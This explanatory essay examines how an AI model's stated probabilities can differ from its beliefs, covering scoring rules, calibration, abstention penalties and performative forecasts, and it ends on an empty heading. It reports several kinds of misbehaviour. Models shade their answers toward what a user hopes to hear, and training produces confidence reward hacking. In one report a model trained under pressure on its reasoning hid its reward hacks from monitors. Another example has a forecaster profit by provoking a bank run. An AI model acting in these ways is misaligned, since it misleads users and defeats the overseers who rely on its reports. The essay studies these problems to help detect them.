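# Separating beliefs from other motives in AI forecasts and confidence reports

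## What a stated probability can contain besides belief

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will state a probability for almost anything, including whether a bill will pass, whether a patient has a disease, or whether the model's own previous answer was right. Ideally the number summarises the evidence available to the model, but other things can shape it too, such as training that rewarded agreeable answers, a penalty for confident errors, or the answer's own effect on events. Probabilities stated by human experts raise the same problem, and economists, weather forecasters and survey researchers worked on it long before language models existed.

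Suppose a founder describes a new company to a model and asks how likely it is to succeed, and the model answers 80%. That answer could have at least three explanations. The model's estimate may be 80%. Its estimate may be 60%, with the answer shifted towards what the founder hopes to hear. Or its estimate may be 60% and the wording of the question may have accidentally pushed the answer up, so that another phrasing would have produced 50% or 65%. The difference matters to a founder deciding whether to leave a job, but the founder can't tell from the number alone which explanation is right.

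### The parts of a report

The accounts are easier to compare in log-odds than in percentages. The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), which is 0 for 50%, 0.41 for 60% and 1.39 for 80%. Evidence of a given strength always moves an estimate by the same amount on this scale. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of people and a test that is ten times as likely to be positive for people who have it as for people who don't. A positive result raises the probability of disease from 0.1% to about 1%. For someone who started with an even chance of having the disease, the same result would raise it from 50% to 91%. The changes are about 0.9 and 41 percentage points, but both are 2.3 in log-odds, the natural logarithm of ten.

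The model's answer, or report, then breaks down into a sum, with every term in log-odds:

report = belief + side motives + noise

| Account of the 80% | Belief | Side motive | Noise | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain estimate | 1.39 (80%) | 0 | 0 | 1.39 (80%) |
| Lean towards the founder's hopes | 0.41 (60%) | 0.98 | 0 | 1.39 (80%) |
| Accident of wording | 0.41 (60%) | 0 | 0.98 | 1.39 (80%) |

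A lean of 0.98 moves the answer as far as evidence that is 2.7 times as likely to appear if the company is going to succeed as if it is going to fail. The sum is a simplification because some influences pull every answer towards 50% instead of pushing them all in the same direction, and the size of the side-motive term then depends on the belief.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) treats a model's belief as a single hidden number that an observer infers from some of the model's outputs and uses to predict the others. This worked well for the most capable models tested. Under this definition, a model's belief about the start-up is the degree of confidence that best explains its answers and choices on the question, taken together. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) uses "belief" more narrowly, for the elicited probability itself, which it calls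 a behavioural commitment. Under that definition, the founder's 80% is the belief, and a lean can only appear as a change from one condition to another. The sum requires the broader definition because it allows a report and a belief to differ on a single question. Neither definition implies that the model is conscious.

A side motive is also a description of behaviour. A report shows one if it changes when approval, a penalty or some other consequence of the answer changes but the evidence on the question does not. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that fine-tuning or preference training could lead a model to state systematically distorted probabilities. A model could acquire this habit without a conscious wish to please or anything resembling a plan. People can also show the pattern without bad faith. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld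 (1999) showed in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* that an expert's own stakes in an event can change which stated probability maximises their expected utility.

### Why one report cannot identify its parts

The founder has one number and three unknowns, so any belief fits if the side motive is the right size. For example, a belief of 10% (−2.20 in log-odds) would fit with a lean of 3.58.

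Repeating the question helps with only one of the terms, the accidents of wording. The founder could ask it in fifty different wordings and average the answers in log-odds. If the accidents of wording push some answers up and others down, they cancel. Repeating the *same* wording fifty times would help less, because it would push the answer the same way each time. If the average settles at 60%, the third account was right. If it stays at 80%, the founder knows the total of belief and side motive very precisely but still doesn't know how much each contributes. Statisticians call this a failure of identification, meaning that no amount of such data could determine the quantity.

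Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that an observer who knows everything an agent does still needs some outside assumption to split that behaviour into a goal and a "planner", the reasoning that turns the goal into action. Any goal fits any behaviour, because some planner ignores the goal and produces the observed actions regardless. Preferring the simplest explanation does not help much, because some of the simplest are degenerate, such as one in which the agent has no goal. For every reasonable explanation there is also another of about equal complexity in which the agent has the opposite goal and pursues it backwards. By analogy, a model tuned to please founders could answer 80%, and so could a model tuned to discourage them that misjudges which answers discourage. The theorem concerns goals and planning,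 not probabilities, so it carries over only loosely, but the need for an outside assumption does seem to apply to probabilities too.

### What other data can add

The most direct way to separate belief from other motives is to ask the same question under a different incentive, for a different audience, or with the information credited to a different source. Suppose the model rates the same business plan at 80% when the founder asks and at 60% when an investor with no stake in the company asks. If the model's belief is the same in both conversations, subtracting one report from the other in log-odds cancels the belief, and the remaining 0.98 is the difference in the effect of other motives.

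The subtraction can mislead in two ways. First, the belief may differ between the two conversations, since a founder's confidence is itself some evidence about the company. For this reason Atwell and colleagues, in their work on sycophancy (a model's tendency to move further towards the user's view than the user's evidence warrants), credit an opinion to a third party in one condition and to the user in another. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that a language model's beliefs depend far more on context than a person's do, and that models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A new audience could therefore change the belief along with the motive. Second, the subtraction cancels any motive present in both conversations, so a model that is too kind about start-ups to everyone would show no difference.

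The model's choices are another source of data. In a fresh conversation, the model might have to decide whether to put a client's savings into each of the companies it rated at 80%. If the companies it picks succeed more often than those it declines, its choices drew on information that the 80% left out. Yamin and colleagues built a test on this idea and found such information in medical diagnosis tasks. They caution that a sufficiently sophisticated agent that misreported on purpose could pass the test by acting in line with its false report.

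### Scoring reports against outcomes

The most familiar way to check stated probabilities is to compare them with what happened. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and likewise at every other level. If a model gives each of a hundred start-ups an 80% chance of success and 60 succeed, it is not calibrated at that level.

The Brier score takes the squared gap between each forecast's probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, and averages these over all forecasts. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the company succeeds and 0.64 if it fails. If companies have a 60% chance of success, a forecast of 80% scores 0.28 on average, while a forecast of 60% scores 0.24, the lowest average possible. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by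 stating their true probability, whatever it is.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher number than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two companies that succeeded had received 80% and 60%, and two that failed had received 70% and 30%. The success has the higher number in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A bias that shifted all four reports by the same amount would not change their order or the AUROC.

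Good calibration would not settle the founder's question, partly because an evaluator can recalibrate a biased reporter whose bias is constant. If the model adds 0.98 to the log-odds of every answer it gives a founder, the evaluator can subtract 0.98 and read 80% as 60%. Evaluators usually use Platt scaling, which multiplies the log-odds by one fitted number and adds another. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) applied it to forecasts from several models. For the four that had not gone through the paper's own training, Brier scores fell by 0.077 to 0.102, while no model's AUROC moved by more than 0.003. Most of those four models' shortfall in Brier score therefore came from the scale of their numbers, not their ranking. The correction works equally well whether the distortion came from flattery or from training data full of success stories, so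 its success is not evidence about the cause.

The correction also depends on the bias staying constant. Language models often hedge towards 50%, and one remedy is to move every forecast away from it. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) shows that this is a form of Platt scaling. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) tried a fixed adjustment, multiplying all log-odds by the square root of three, so that 80% becomes 92%. The forecasts got slightly worse, with the Brier score rising from 0.1517 to 0.1542, so the adjustment did not match whatever hedging they contained.

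Averages can also hide opposite errors. Imagine that the model says 70% to a hundred founders, of whom 60 succeed, and 70% to a hundred sceptical investors about other companies, of which 80 succeed. In total, 140 of the 200 companies succeeded, so the record looks perfect, though the model overestimated the founders' chances and underestimated those of the other companies. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a real forecasting system that was overconfident on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and underconfident on questions from DBnomics, a database of economic statistics. The paper gives this as an example of why each source may need its own correction.

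A model could even be calibrated at every level, for every audience, and still conceal what it believes. Suppose half of all start-ups have a 90% chance of success and half have a 30% chance, and the model can tell which is which but says 60% to everyone to avoid giving offence. Its reports are calibrated because 60% of the start-ups succeed. The other two measures are worse than they would be with candid reports: the AUROC is 0.5, and the Brier score is 0.24 instead of 0.15. But an evaluator who did not know that the model could tell the companies apart would read these scores as ignorance. Yamin and colleagues saw a milder gap between what models stated and what they knew in their medical data, where the models' choices carried extra information about the diagnosis even after the stated probabilities were recalibrated.

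### False reports and honest mistakes

Rain forecasts from The Weather Channel, an American broadcaster, show a bias whose cause is disputed. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, compared 14 months of its forecasts for 42 places with what fell. Same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated, but when the forecast was 20%, it rained only 5.5% of the time. That gap is 1.46 in log-odds. The bias is not constant across forecasts, since subtracting 1.46 everywhere would turn a well-calibrated 60% into 26%.

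Nate Silver, quoted in the blog post *the weatherman is not a moron* (2012), attributes the bias to forecasters' wish to avoid blame. Viewers do not mind a fine day after a forecast of rain, but they curse the forecaster when unexpected rain ruins a picnic. Bickel and Kim suspected the software. Forecasters edited a description rather than the probability itself, for instance changing "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and a program then made the smallest adjustment to the underlying numbers that fitted the new words. The program counted anything up to 29% as dry and seems to have treated all dry forecasts as nearly equivalent. Both explanations predict too many 20% forecasts on days that stay dry, so outcomes alone cannot show which is right, but the forecasters' own judgements before the software adjusted them might.

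*What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) distinguishes a forecast's consistency, or how well it matches the forecaster's judgement, from its quality, or how well it matches what happens. Calibration, the Brier score and AUROC all measure quality. Side motives reduce consistency, but there is no record of the forecaster's judgement to check the forecast against, because nobody observes that judgement directly.

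In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give similar formal definitions for AI systems. An answer is truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it is the most probable answer according to the system's own model of the world. This extends naturally to probabilities, where a report is honest if it matches the belief. A model that believes 80%, says 80% and turns out to be wrong about start-ups has made an honest mistake, and needs better evidence or reasoning. If it believes 60% but says 80%, its report is false even if the company succeeds. If Bickel and Kim are right, the Weather Channel's software distorted the number when reporting it, which fits neither case. That distortion belongs under noise in the sum above, though repetition would not average it away.

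Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method that relies only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even when all of the feedback is correct. Their example is a model trained on a human engineer's labels to say whether computer code works. It may learn to report whether the code works, or it may learn to predict what the engineer would say. The two policies give the same answers and earn the same rewards on code that the engineer can judge, but they give different answers when the code has a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find.

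## How rewards and penalties shift a reported probability

Under the Brier score, forecasters get the best expected result by reporting what they believe, but only if the score is all they stand to gain or lose. A side payoff, a reward or penalty that depends on the reported number and not on its accuracy, moves the best report away from the belief. For simple side payoffs, a short calculation gives the size of the shift.

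### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Let p be the forecaster's belief that an event will happen, and r the probability that the forecaster reports. The Brier score charges (1 − r)² if the event happens and r² if it does not, so the expected charge is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

Both sides expand to r² − 2pr + p. The term p(1 − p) comes from uncertainty about the event, and the forecaster cannot change it. The term (r − p)² is 0 when r equals p and positive otherwise, so the forecaster minimizes the expected penalty by reporting honestly.

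### Adding a side payoff

Now let the forecaster also receive k for each unit of reported probability, so that a report of 80% brings in 0.8k. The payoff could stand for a founder's approval, which grows with the number. If w is the weight on accuracy, the expected payoff is

kr − w[(r − p)² + p(1 − p)]

Its slope in r is k − 2w(r − p), which is zero at

r = p + k/(2w)

If this value lies above 1 or below 0, the best report is 1 or 0. With p = 0.6, k = 0.4 and w = 1, the best report is 0.8, which is how a belief of 60% led to the 80% that the founder heard. Raising the report from 0.6 to 0.8 reduces expected accuracy by 0.2², or 0.04, and increases approval by 0.08. A negative k, such as one reflecting a reviewer's preference for caution, lowers the report in the same way.

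Even a tiny side reward shifts the reported probability, because the expected accuracy penalty grows with the square of the misstatement while the side reward grows in proportion to it. Reporting a probability one percentage point above the believed one worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0001. Doubling the weight on accuracy halves the shift but does not remove it.

The limits at 0 and 1 also lose information. With the same k and w, every belief from 80% upwards produces a report of 100%, so a reader can't tell a belief of 80% from one of 99%. If the report is below 100%, an evaluator who knew k and w could solve the formula for the belief. The formula also assumes that the report doesn't affect the event, which is false if, for example, an investor reads the forecast and funds the company.

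For a language model, k and w describe what its training rewarded, and the model need not do the calculation. Training may leave the model's reports far from the best one, so the formula is a more reliable guide to the direction in which rewards push a report than to the report the model ends up giving.

### The log score near 0 and 1

The logarithmic score, or log score, is another proper scoring rule. It pays ln r if the event happens and ln(1 − r) if it does not, and both amounts are zero or negative. A forecaster who reports 0% for an event that then happens loses an infinite amount, whereas the worst possible Brier score is 1. With the same side payoff, the best report under the log score satisfies

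r = p + (k/w) × r(1 − r)

The factor r(1 − r) is 0.25 at 50% and shrinks towards zero at both ends of the scale, and the lean usually shrinks with it. With k = 0.4 and w = 1, the two rules give the following reports:

| Belief | Best report, Brier score | Best report, log score |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 30% | 15% |
| 60% | 80% | 69% |
| 90% | 100% | 93% |
| 99% | 100% | 99.3% |

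The log score penalizes a small error near 50% about twice as much as the Brier score does, so part of the gap in the middle of the table comes from the scores' different units. Units don't explain the gap at the ends, where a modest side payoff can turn "almost certain" into "certain" under the Brier score but never under the log score. The log score gives less protection to low probabilities when the side payoff is large. If k were 2 and w were 1, a forecaster who thought an event almost impossible would do best to report about 50%.

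An evaluator would also need to correct for the two rules differently. In the table's example, the lean under the log score is between 0.34 and 0.51 in log-odds for every belief, so subtracting a fixed amount of log-odds would nearly undo it. Under the Brier score, the lean is constant in percentage points, but in log-odds it is 0.98 for a belief of 60% and 3.27 for a belief of 1%, so no single subtraction in log-odds would remove both.

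### Scoring a model's confidence in its own answer

When a model chooses both an answer and a confidence in that answer, the Brier score alone can favor a useless answer over one that is probably right. A model that gives an answer with a 60% chance of being right, and reports 60%, receives an average penalty of 0.24. If it instead gave an answer that was certain to be wrong and reported 0%, its confidence would still be honest and its penalty would be zero.

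Adding one point for each correct answer removes this incentive. With an honest report, the expected reward becomes p − p(1 − p), which equals p². This rises with p, so the most likely answer earns the highest expected reward. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) gives general conditions under which a reward encourages both accuracy and calibration, and shows experimentally that "confidence reward hacking" can arise on practical datasets when a reward fails those conditions. It also describes some reward schemes that favour overconfidence and others that favour underconfidence. Developers who train a model to state its confidence can therefore bias its reports with a reward intended to correct them.

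### Penalties for wrong answers

Most tests of language models do not ask for a probability at all. The model either answers or says "I don't know". If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs L points and abstaining earns 0, then answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average, where p is now the model's belief that its answer is correct. This is positive only if

p > L/(1 + L)

| Penalty L | Answer only if belief exceeds | Expected points for answering at 60% |
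|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

To interpret an abstention, an evaluator needs to know the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of L = 9, a model that is 85% sure of an answer maximizes its expected score by saying "I don't know", and an evaluator who took this for ignorance would badly underestimate what the model knows.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) bases an argument on the L = 0 row, where errors carry no penalty and abstaining earns no credit. Under this grading, a guess can only help. Someone who has no idea of a stranger's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it, but is certain to score zero by abstaining. The paper proves more generally that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. A model that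 always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. Of ten widely used benchmarks examined in the paper, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, though its rubric may still rank an abstention below a fair answer that contains an invented fact.

Kalai and colleagues attribute invented facts partly to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. They prove that models will make some errors after this stage. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They use grading to explain why later training has not replaced those errors with "I don't know". They prove that grading creates an incentive to guess, but how much of current models' guessing it caused is an empirical question, and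 the answer depends on how closely developers train towards benchmark scores.

Their remedy is to state the threshold in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90% confident, and state the matching penalty of 9 points for a wrong answer. (For a threshold of 75%, the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) Some school examinations, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have penalised wrong answers in a similar way. When the threshold is stated, a single model can be best at every threshold, because it can adjust how often it answers. Otherwise, whether a cautious or a bold model scores better depends on the penalty.

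This kind of grading affects whether a model answers, but has much less effect on the confidence it states. A model that guesses a birthday and adds that it is only 1% sure loses no points, because the grader ignores the stated confidence. In the side-payoff formula, w is zero for that number, so any k above zero makes 100% the best report.

### Training on human preferences

Preference training is a likely source of such a k. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and reward models learn this preference. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their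 Own Responses* (2026) reviews evidence that reward models often give higher scores to high-confidence responses whether or not they are correct, and that models trained on those scores become overconfident.

The same review mentions two other explanations, which would put the error in different places. One is "preference collapse", in which optimising for human preference leads a model to neglect alternative answers that may be correct and assign too much probability to one answer. This would distort the model's answers and choices as well as its stated confidence, so it would count as a mistaken belief rather than a side motive. The other is that models imitate how people express certainty in writing, a habit they could learn from text alone, with no reward for confidence.

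*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) cites findings that RLHF can worsen overconfidence in stated probabilities and that models are often more overconfident after such training than before. Its experiments used only models that had already been instruction-tuned, so they cannot show which stage of training caused the overconfidence. The paper proposes comparing versions of the same model saved before and after each stage. That would show when the overconfidence appeared, but telling a changed report from a changed belief would still require evidence besides the stated number, such as the model's choices.

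### Stating the penalty in the prompt

Evaluators who cannot change a model's training can still change the incentives described in the prompt. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models they would earn 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for abstaining, and varied the stated penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points. The models then answered or abstained, and in some versions also stated their confidence. The questions came from three sets of very different difficulty: GSM8K (school mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and HLE, or Humanity's Last Exam (questions written to be hard for experts).

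Models kept answering nearly every question despite the penalties, and their stated confidence stayed about the same. On HLE, with penalties of 10 or more, a model should answer only when it is at least 91% sure. GPT-5-mini's stated confidence averaged 67%, yet its decisions agreed with the threshold only 26% of the time. Across the ten models in the HLE results, agreement ranged from 12% to 62%. Explicitly telling models to use their stated confidence when deciding whether to answer changed very little.

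Wang and colleagues also applied the threshold themselves, discarding every answer whose stated confidence fell below it. On HLE this raised the average score of each of the ten models, which they take as a sign that the stated confidences contained useful information the models had not used. The scores only weakly support that conclusion, because all ten averages were still below zero, the score a model would get by abstaining on every question. Most of the improvement could have come from answering less often. The stated confidences on HLE were also far too high. For GPT-4.1-mini they averaged 91%, and the typical gap between confidence and accuracy was 84 percentage points.

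The models' stated confidence did not change with the penalty, which is how a candid model would behave, since a larger penalty for errors doesn't make an answer less likely to be right. But a candid model that followed the instructions would also have abstained more, and these models did not. Their confidence may have stayed constant only because the stated penalty did not affect their behaviour, in which case its stability is not evidence for or against candour. Wang and colleagues raise another possibility, that the decision to answer reflects a model's real estimate better than its stated confidence does.

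A model that does not respond to a stated penalty may still have motives acquired in training. If its training rewarded answers and never abstentions, we would expect it to always answer. Mentioning a 100-point penalty in the prompt does not undo that training, and the model does not actually lose anything. Similarly, a model that had learned to flatter founders might keep adding 0.98 to its log-odds whatever reward the prompt promised for accuracy.

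Other experiments have found that stated rewards and penalties can matter. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) offered models 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". If a model believes its answer has probability p of being correct, answering has the higher expected score only when 2p − 1 exceeds 0.4, which means p must be above 70%. The prompt also asked for the model's confidence and listed five principles, such as telling the truth and making no assumptions without evidence. Whenever a model abstained, the experimenters made it give its best guess to check whether it had withheld mostly wrong answers or had simply answered less often.

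The main test used PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many obscure subjects. These are the results for GPT-5 mini:

| Method | Questions answered | Answers given that were false | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 97% | 53.3% | 99.4% |
| Told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 29.0% | 22.0% | 46.8% |
| Cut-off on stated confidence | 56.4% | 32.3% | 82.2% |
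| I-CALM prompt | 56.4% | 35.5% | 80.8% |

The I-CALM prompt made the model much more selective, and most of the answers it withheld were wrong. But the fall in the share of questions answered, from 97% to 56.4%, does not by itself show that the model weighed the payoffs, because simply allowing it to say "I don't know" cut the number of answers even further. Zong and colleagues found better evidence by varying the payoffs and removing parts of the prompt. The payoff for abstaining had the strongest effect of any component, while asking models for their confidence kept them from abstaining indiscriminately.

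GPT-5 mini still did not follow the 70% rule accurately. If each of its answers had at least a 70% chance of being right, no more than about 30% should have been wrong, but 35.5% were. For this model, applying an external cut-off to its stated confidence worked slightly better at the same number of answers. Averaged over three models, however, the I-CALM prompt separated right answers from wrong ones 28.7% better than the strongest alternative that answered equally often, on a measure that combines the share of errors withheld with the share of correct answers kept.

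The two experiments are compatible, even though both included GPT-5 mini. Wang and colleagues varied the penalty for errors and always gave abstention zero points, whereas Zong and colleagues gave abstention a positive value and added advice about honesty. They also used different questions. Models may respond to a sentence that makes abstaining sound acceptable and still fail to work out what a 50-point penalty implies. If so, the payoffs in I-CALM worked partly as an instruction, and the size of the response would be a poor measure of how much real rewards change the model's reports.

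A penalty can also be part of training. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes Reinforced Hesitation, a method that trains separate policies for answering or abstaining under different penalties. The paper mainly compares it with a model trained on a Brier-style reward to state its confidence, to which the evaluators then apply a cutoff of L/(1 + L). Both approaches train the model on actual rewards instead of only describing them in a prompt.

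Some models also consider training rewards that the prompt doesn't mention. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) found that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its answers might be used to train later models, even in tests with no mention of training. Their best guess is that this resulted from reward-seeking during reinforcement learning. OpenAI lists similar examples from the training of an internal model, including cases in which the model considered how training might favour one forecast over another. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that such a model will treat a question as free of consequences just because the prompt includes "there is no penalty for a wrong answer".

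### Training pressure on written reasoning

In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* described training that changed what a model wrote much more than what it did, in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, to estimate what happens when training acts on a model's written reasoning as well as its solutions. The concern was reward hacking, or taking a shortcut that earns a high score without properly doing the task, such as writing code that passes the tests but does not solve the problem. When training acts on the reasoning, openly discussing a shortcut can lower the model's reward.

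During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of reward hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% increase applies to the hacks themselves, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were roughly 126 at the end. The number that the model mentioned in its reasoning fell only from about 89 to about 80, while the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. Anyone who had monitored the model by reading its reasoning would have wrongly concluded that shortcuts were disappearing.

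In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking at a roughly constant rate. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the model to mention hacking less. It is weaker evidence about the shortcuts themselves, which might have become more common during training anyway.

Training could easily have the same effect on stated confidence as on written reasoning. If training penalised the phrase "I'm 95% sure" whenever the answer was wrong, without rewarding justified confidence, a model could learn to say "70%" every time without changing its answers. Its reports would look more modest, but it would make errors as often as before. Google could detect the change in its own case because it could compare the model's solutions with what the model wrote about them.

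## Forecasts that influence decisions or outcomes

The formulas so far assumed that a report has no effect on the event. But forecasts often do affect events, because people act on them, and this can give a forecaster a reason to misreport in two situations. First, the forecaster may care which decision the reader makes. For example, a meteorologist may want the town to expect rain because it would then hire a hall that the meteorologist's cousin owns. Second, the forecaster may care only about its accuracy score but be able to raise that score by making the event easier to predict, so its report can differ from its belief even without a side payoff.

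When a forecast changes the odds, "belief" means the probability that the forecaster gives the event once the report is out.

### How a proper score can reward a misleading forecast

Suppose investors put more money into a start-up when its published chance of success is higher, so that publishing a probability r makes the start-up succeed with probability 0.1 + 0.8r. The only accurate forecast is then 50%, the solution to r = 0.1 + 0.8r.

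| Report | Chance of success after the report | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 25% | 30% | 0.21 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 75% | 70% | 0.21 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

The accurate report has the worst expected score of any report. Normally the forecaster cannot change the p(1 − p) part of the expected Brier loss. Here a report of 100% cuts that part from 0.25 to 0.09, while the misstatement adds only 0.01 to the loss. Reports of 0% and 100% also have the same expected score, although one makes the company very likely to fail and the other makes it very likely to succeed.

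The log score does not remove the incentive. Its unlimited penalty rules out reports of exactly 0% and 100%, but the best-scoring reports are still about 4% and 96%, after which the company succeeds 13% and 87% of the time, respectively. An evaluator who looked only at outcomes would see a slightly overconfident forecaster with a good score, and could not tell that the company would have succeeded half the time if the forecaster had reported 50%.

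Researchers call this performative prediction, a term Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and gives examples of both self-defeating and self-fulfilling forecasts. Drivers who follow a navigation app's prediction of the fastest route can congest it until it is no longer the fastest. Some American school districts predict which students are unlikely to graduate and give them extra help, so they want the predictions to turn out wrong.

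Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, showed that the problem in the start-up example is general. For every strictly proper scoring rule (one under which honesty is the only best policy when forecasts have no influence), there are situations with a single accurate forecast in which some other forecast scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions about how smoothly events respond to forecasts, a best-scoring report that lies strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never accurate. The reason is similar to the one for side payoffs. Close to the accurate report, a small misstatement barely lowers the score through lost accuracy, but it usually has a larger effect on the score by changing how uncertain the event is.

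For a yes-or-no event under the Brier score, the gap between the report with the best expected score and the forecaster's belief is at most the report's distance from 50% times the strength of the influence, which is the largest number of percentage points by which the event's probability moves for each point of the report. Suppose a report of r gives the event a probability of 0.64 + 0.2r. A report of 80% would be accurate, but a report of 90% has the best expected score, and it gives the event an 82% chance. The gap of 8 points equals the limit, 0.2 × 40. Reporting 90% instead of 80% lowers the expected loss only from 0.160 to 0.154, so a real forecaster might never find this improvement, but one that optimised its score thoroughly would.

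Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five possible outcomes, with the forecasts' influence on those outcomes generated at random. In the 948 runs that finished, the straight-line distance between the best list of five probabilities and the true one averaged 0.100. These were toy settings, and nobody knows how strongly real events respond to AI forecasts.

Changing the scoring rule helps only to a limited extent. For yes-or-no events, some rule can make the error as small as desired if there is a known limit on how strongly the forecast can influence the event. But any such rule must reward accuracy vastly more at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of paying a human expert millions of dollars near a probability of two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily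 small.

In the paper's bank run example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether depositors will rush to withdraw their money, and readers react to the prediction. Under the paper's reaction formula, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each make the actual probability of a run match the forecast. But a forecast of 100% gets the best expected Brier score. It produces a run 94.6% of the time and has an expected loss of 0.054, compared with 0.09 for the accurate forecast of 10%. An AI scored this way would therefore do best by making a run likely, even if it had no interest in banks.

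A trainer can avoid this incentive by treating the outcomes that followed the last forecast as fixed, fitting the next forecast to them, and repeating. The forecaster then gets credit only for matching what happened, not for influencing it. If the start-up forecaster began at 90%, companies would succeed 82% of the time. A forecast of 82% would then lead to a 76% success rate, and the sequence would settle at 50%. In the bank example, though, a forecaster that started above 60% would settle at 90%, and one that started below 60% would settle at 10%. Both final forecasts are accurate, so whether a run is probable depends on where the forecaster happened to start.

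Ordinary training on past events also doesn't reward influence, because a forecast can't change the past. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists ways a model might still come to exploit its influence. It might search through possible answers for the one with the best expected score, or developers might keep whichever deployed models score best. A model trained only on past events might also learn to maximise its score and keep doing so when it forecasts events it can affect.

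### Compensating a forecaster for its interest in a decision

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) studies forecasters who have a stake in the decisions their forecasts inform. For example, a mayor plans an outdoor ceremony but will hire a banquet hall if the forecast chance of rain is high enough. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if the mayor hires it. The choice of venue does not affect the weather, so the forecast influences only the decision.

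Suppose the mayor moves indoors if the forecast is above 40%, and the kickback is worth 0.05 on the Brier scale. Misstating a probability by d worsens the expected score by d². A forecaster who believes 30% would lose about 0.01 by reporting just over 40%, and would gain 0.05 from the kickback. Exaggerating is worthwhile for any belief between about 18% and 40%, and a forecaster with any of those beliefs would report just over 40%. An unusually large number of forecasts just above a known threshold is therefore a warning sign, though rounding could also produce one.

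Boutilier proposes paying the forecaster a proper score minus the value to the forecaster of the decision the mayor takes. If the mayor hires the hall, the forecaster receives the kickback from the owner and loses the same amount from the mayor's payment. The forecaster's total is then the proper score, which honesty maximises. Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal in this setting has this form.

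The forecaster may refuse such a deal because it takes away the kickback. To ensure that the forecaster accepts, the mayor may have to add a payment as large as the biggest difference the decision could make to the forecaster. Boutilier therefore recommends using experts who have little stake in the decision, whose interests already align with the decision maker's, or who cannot refuse.

The mayor can promise to deduct the value of whichever decision follows without revealing the 40% threshold in advance. But the mayor does need to know what each decision is worth to the forecaster under each outcome, in the same units as the score. If the mayor knows each value only to within a range of 0.01, and consistently deducts the bottom of the range, an incentive of up to 0.01 remains. Under the Brier score, that is enough to make a misstatement of up to 10 percentage points worthwhile for the forecaster.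 However, such misstatements benefit the forecaster only near the threshold, where the mayor loses little by choosing the wrong venue.

An evaluator of a language model usually doesn't know these values, and often wants the forecast partly to find out whether the model has any such interest. Deducting a guessed value could create a bias where none existed. The rule seems better suited to cases where the interest is known, such as a consultant's commission.

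### A separate forecast for each possible reaction

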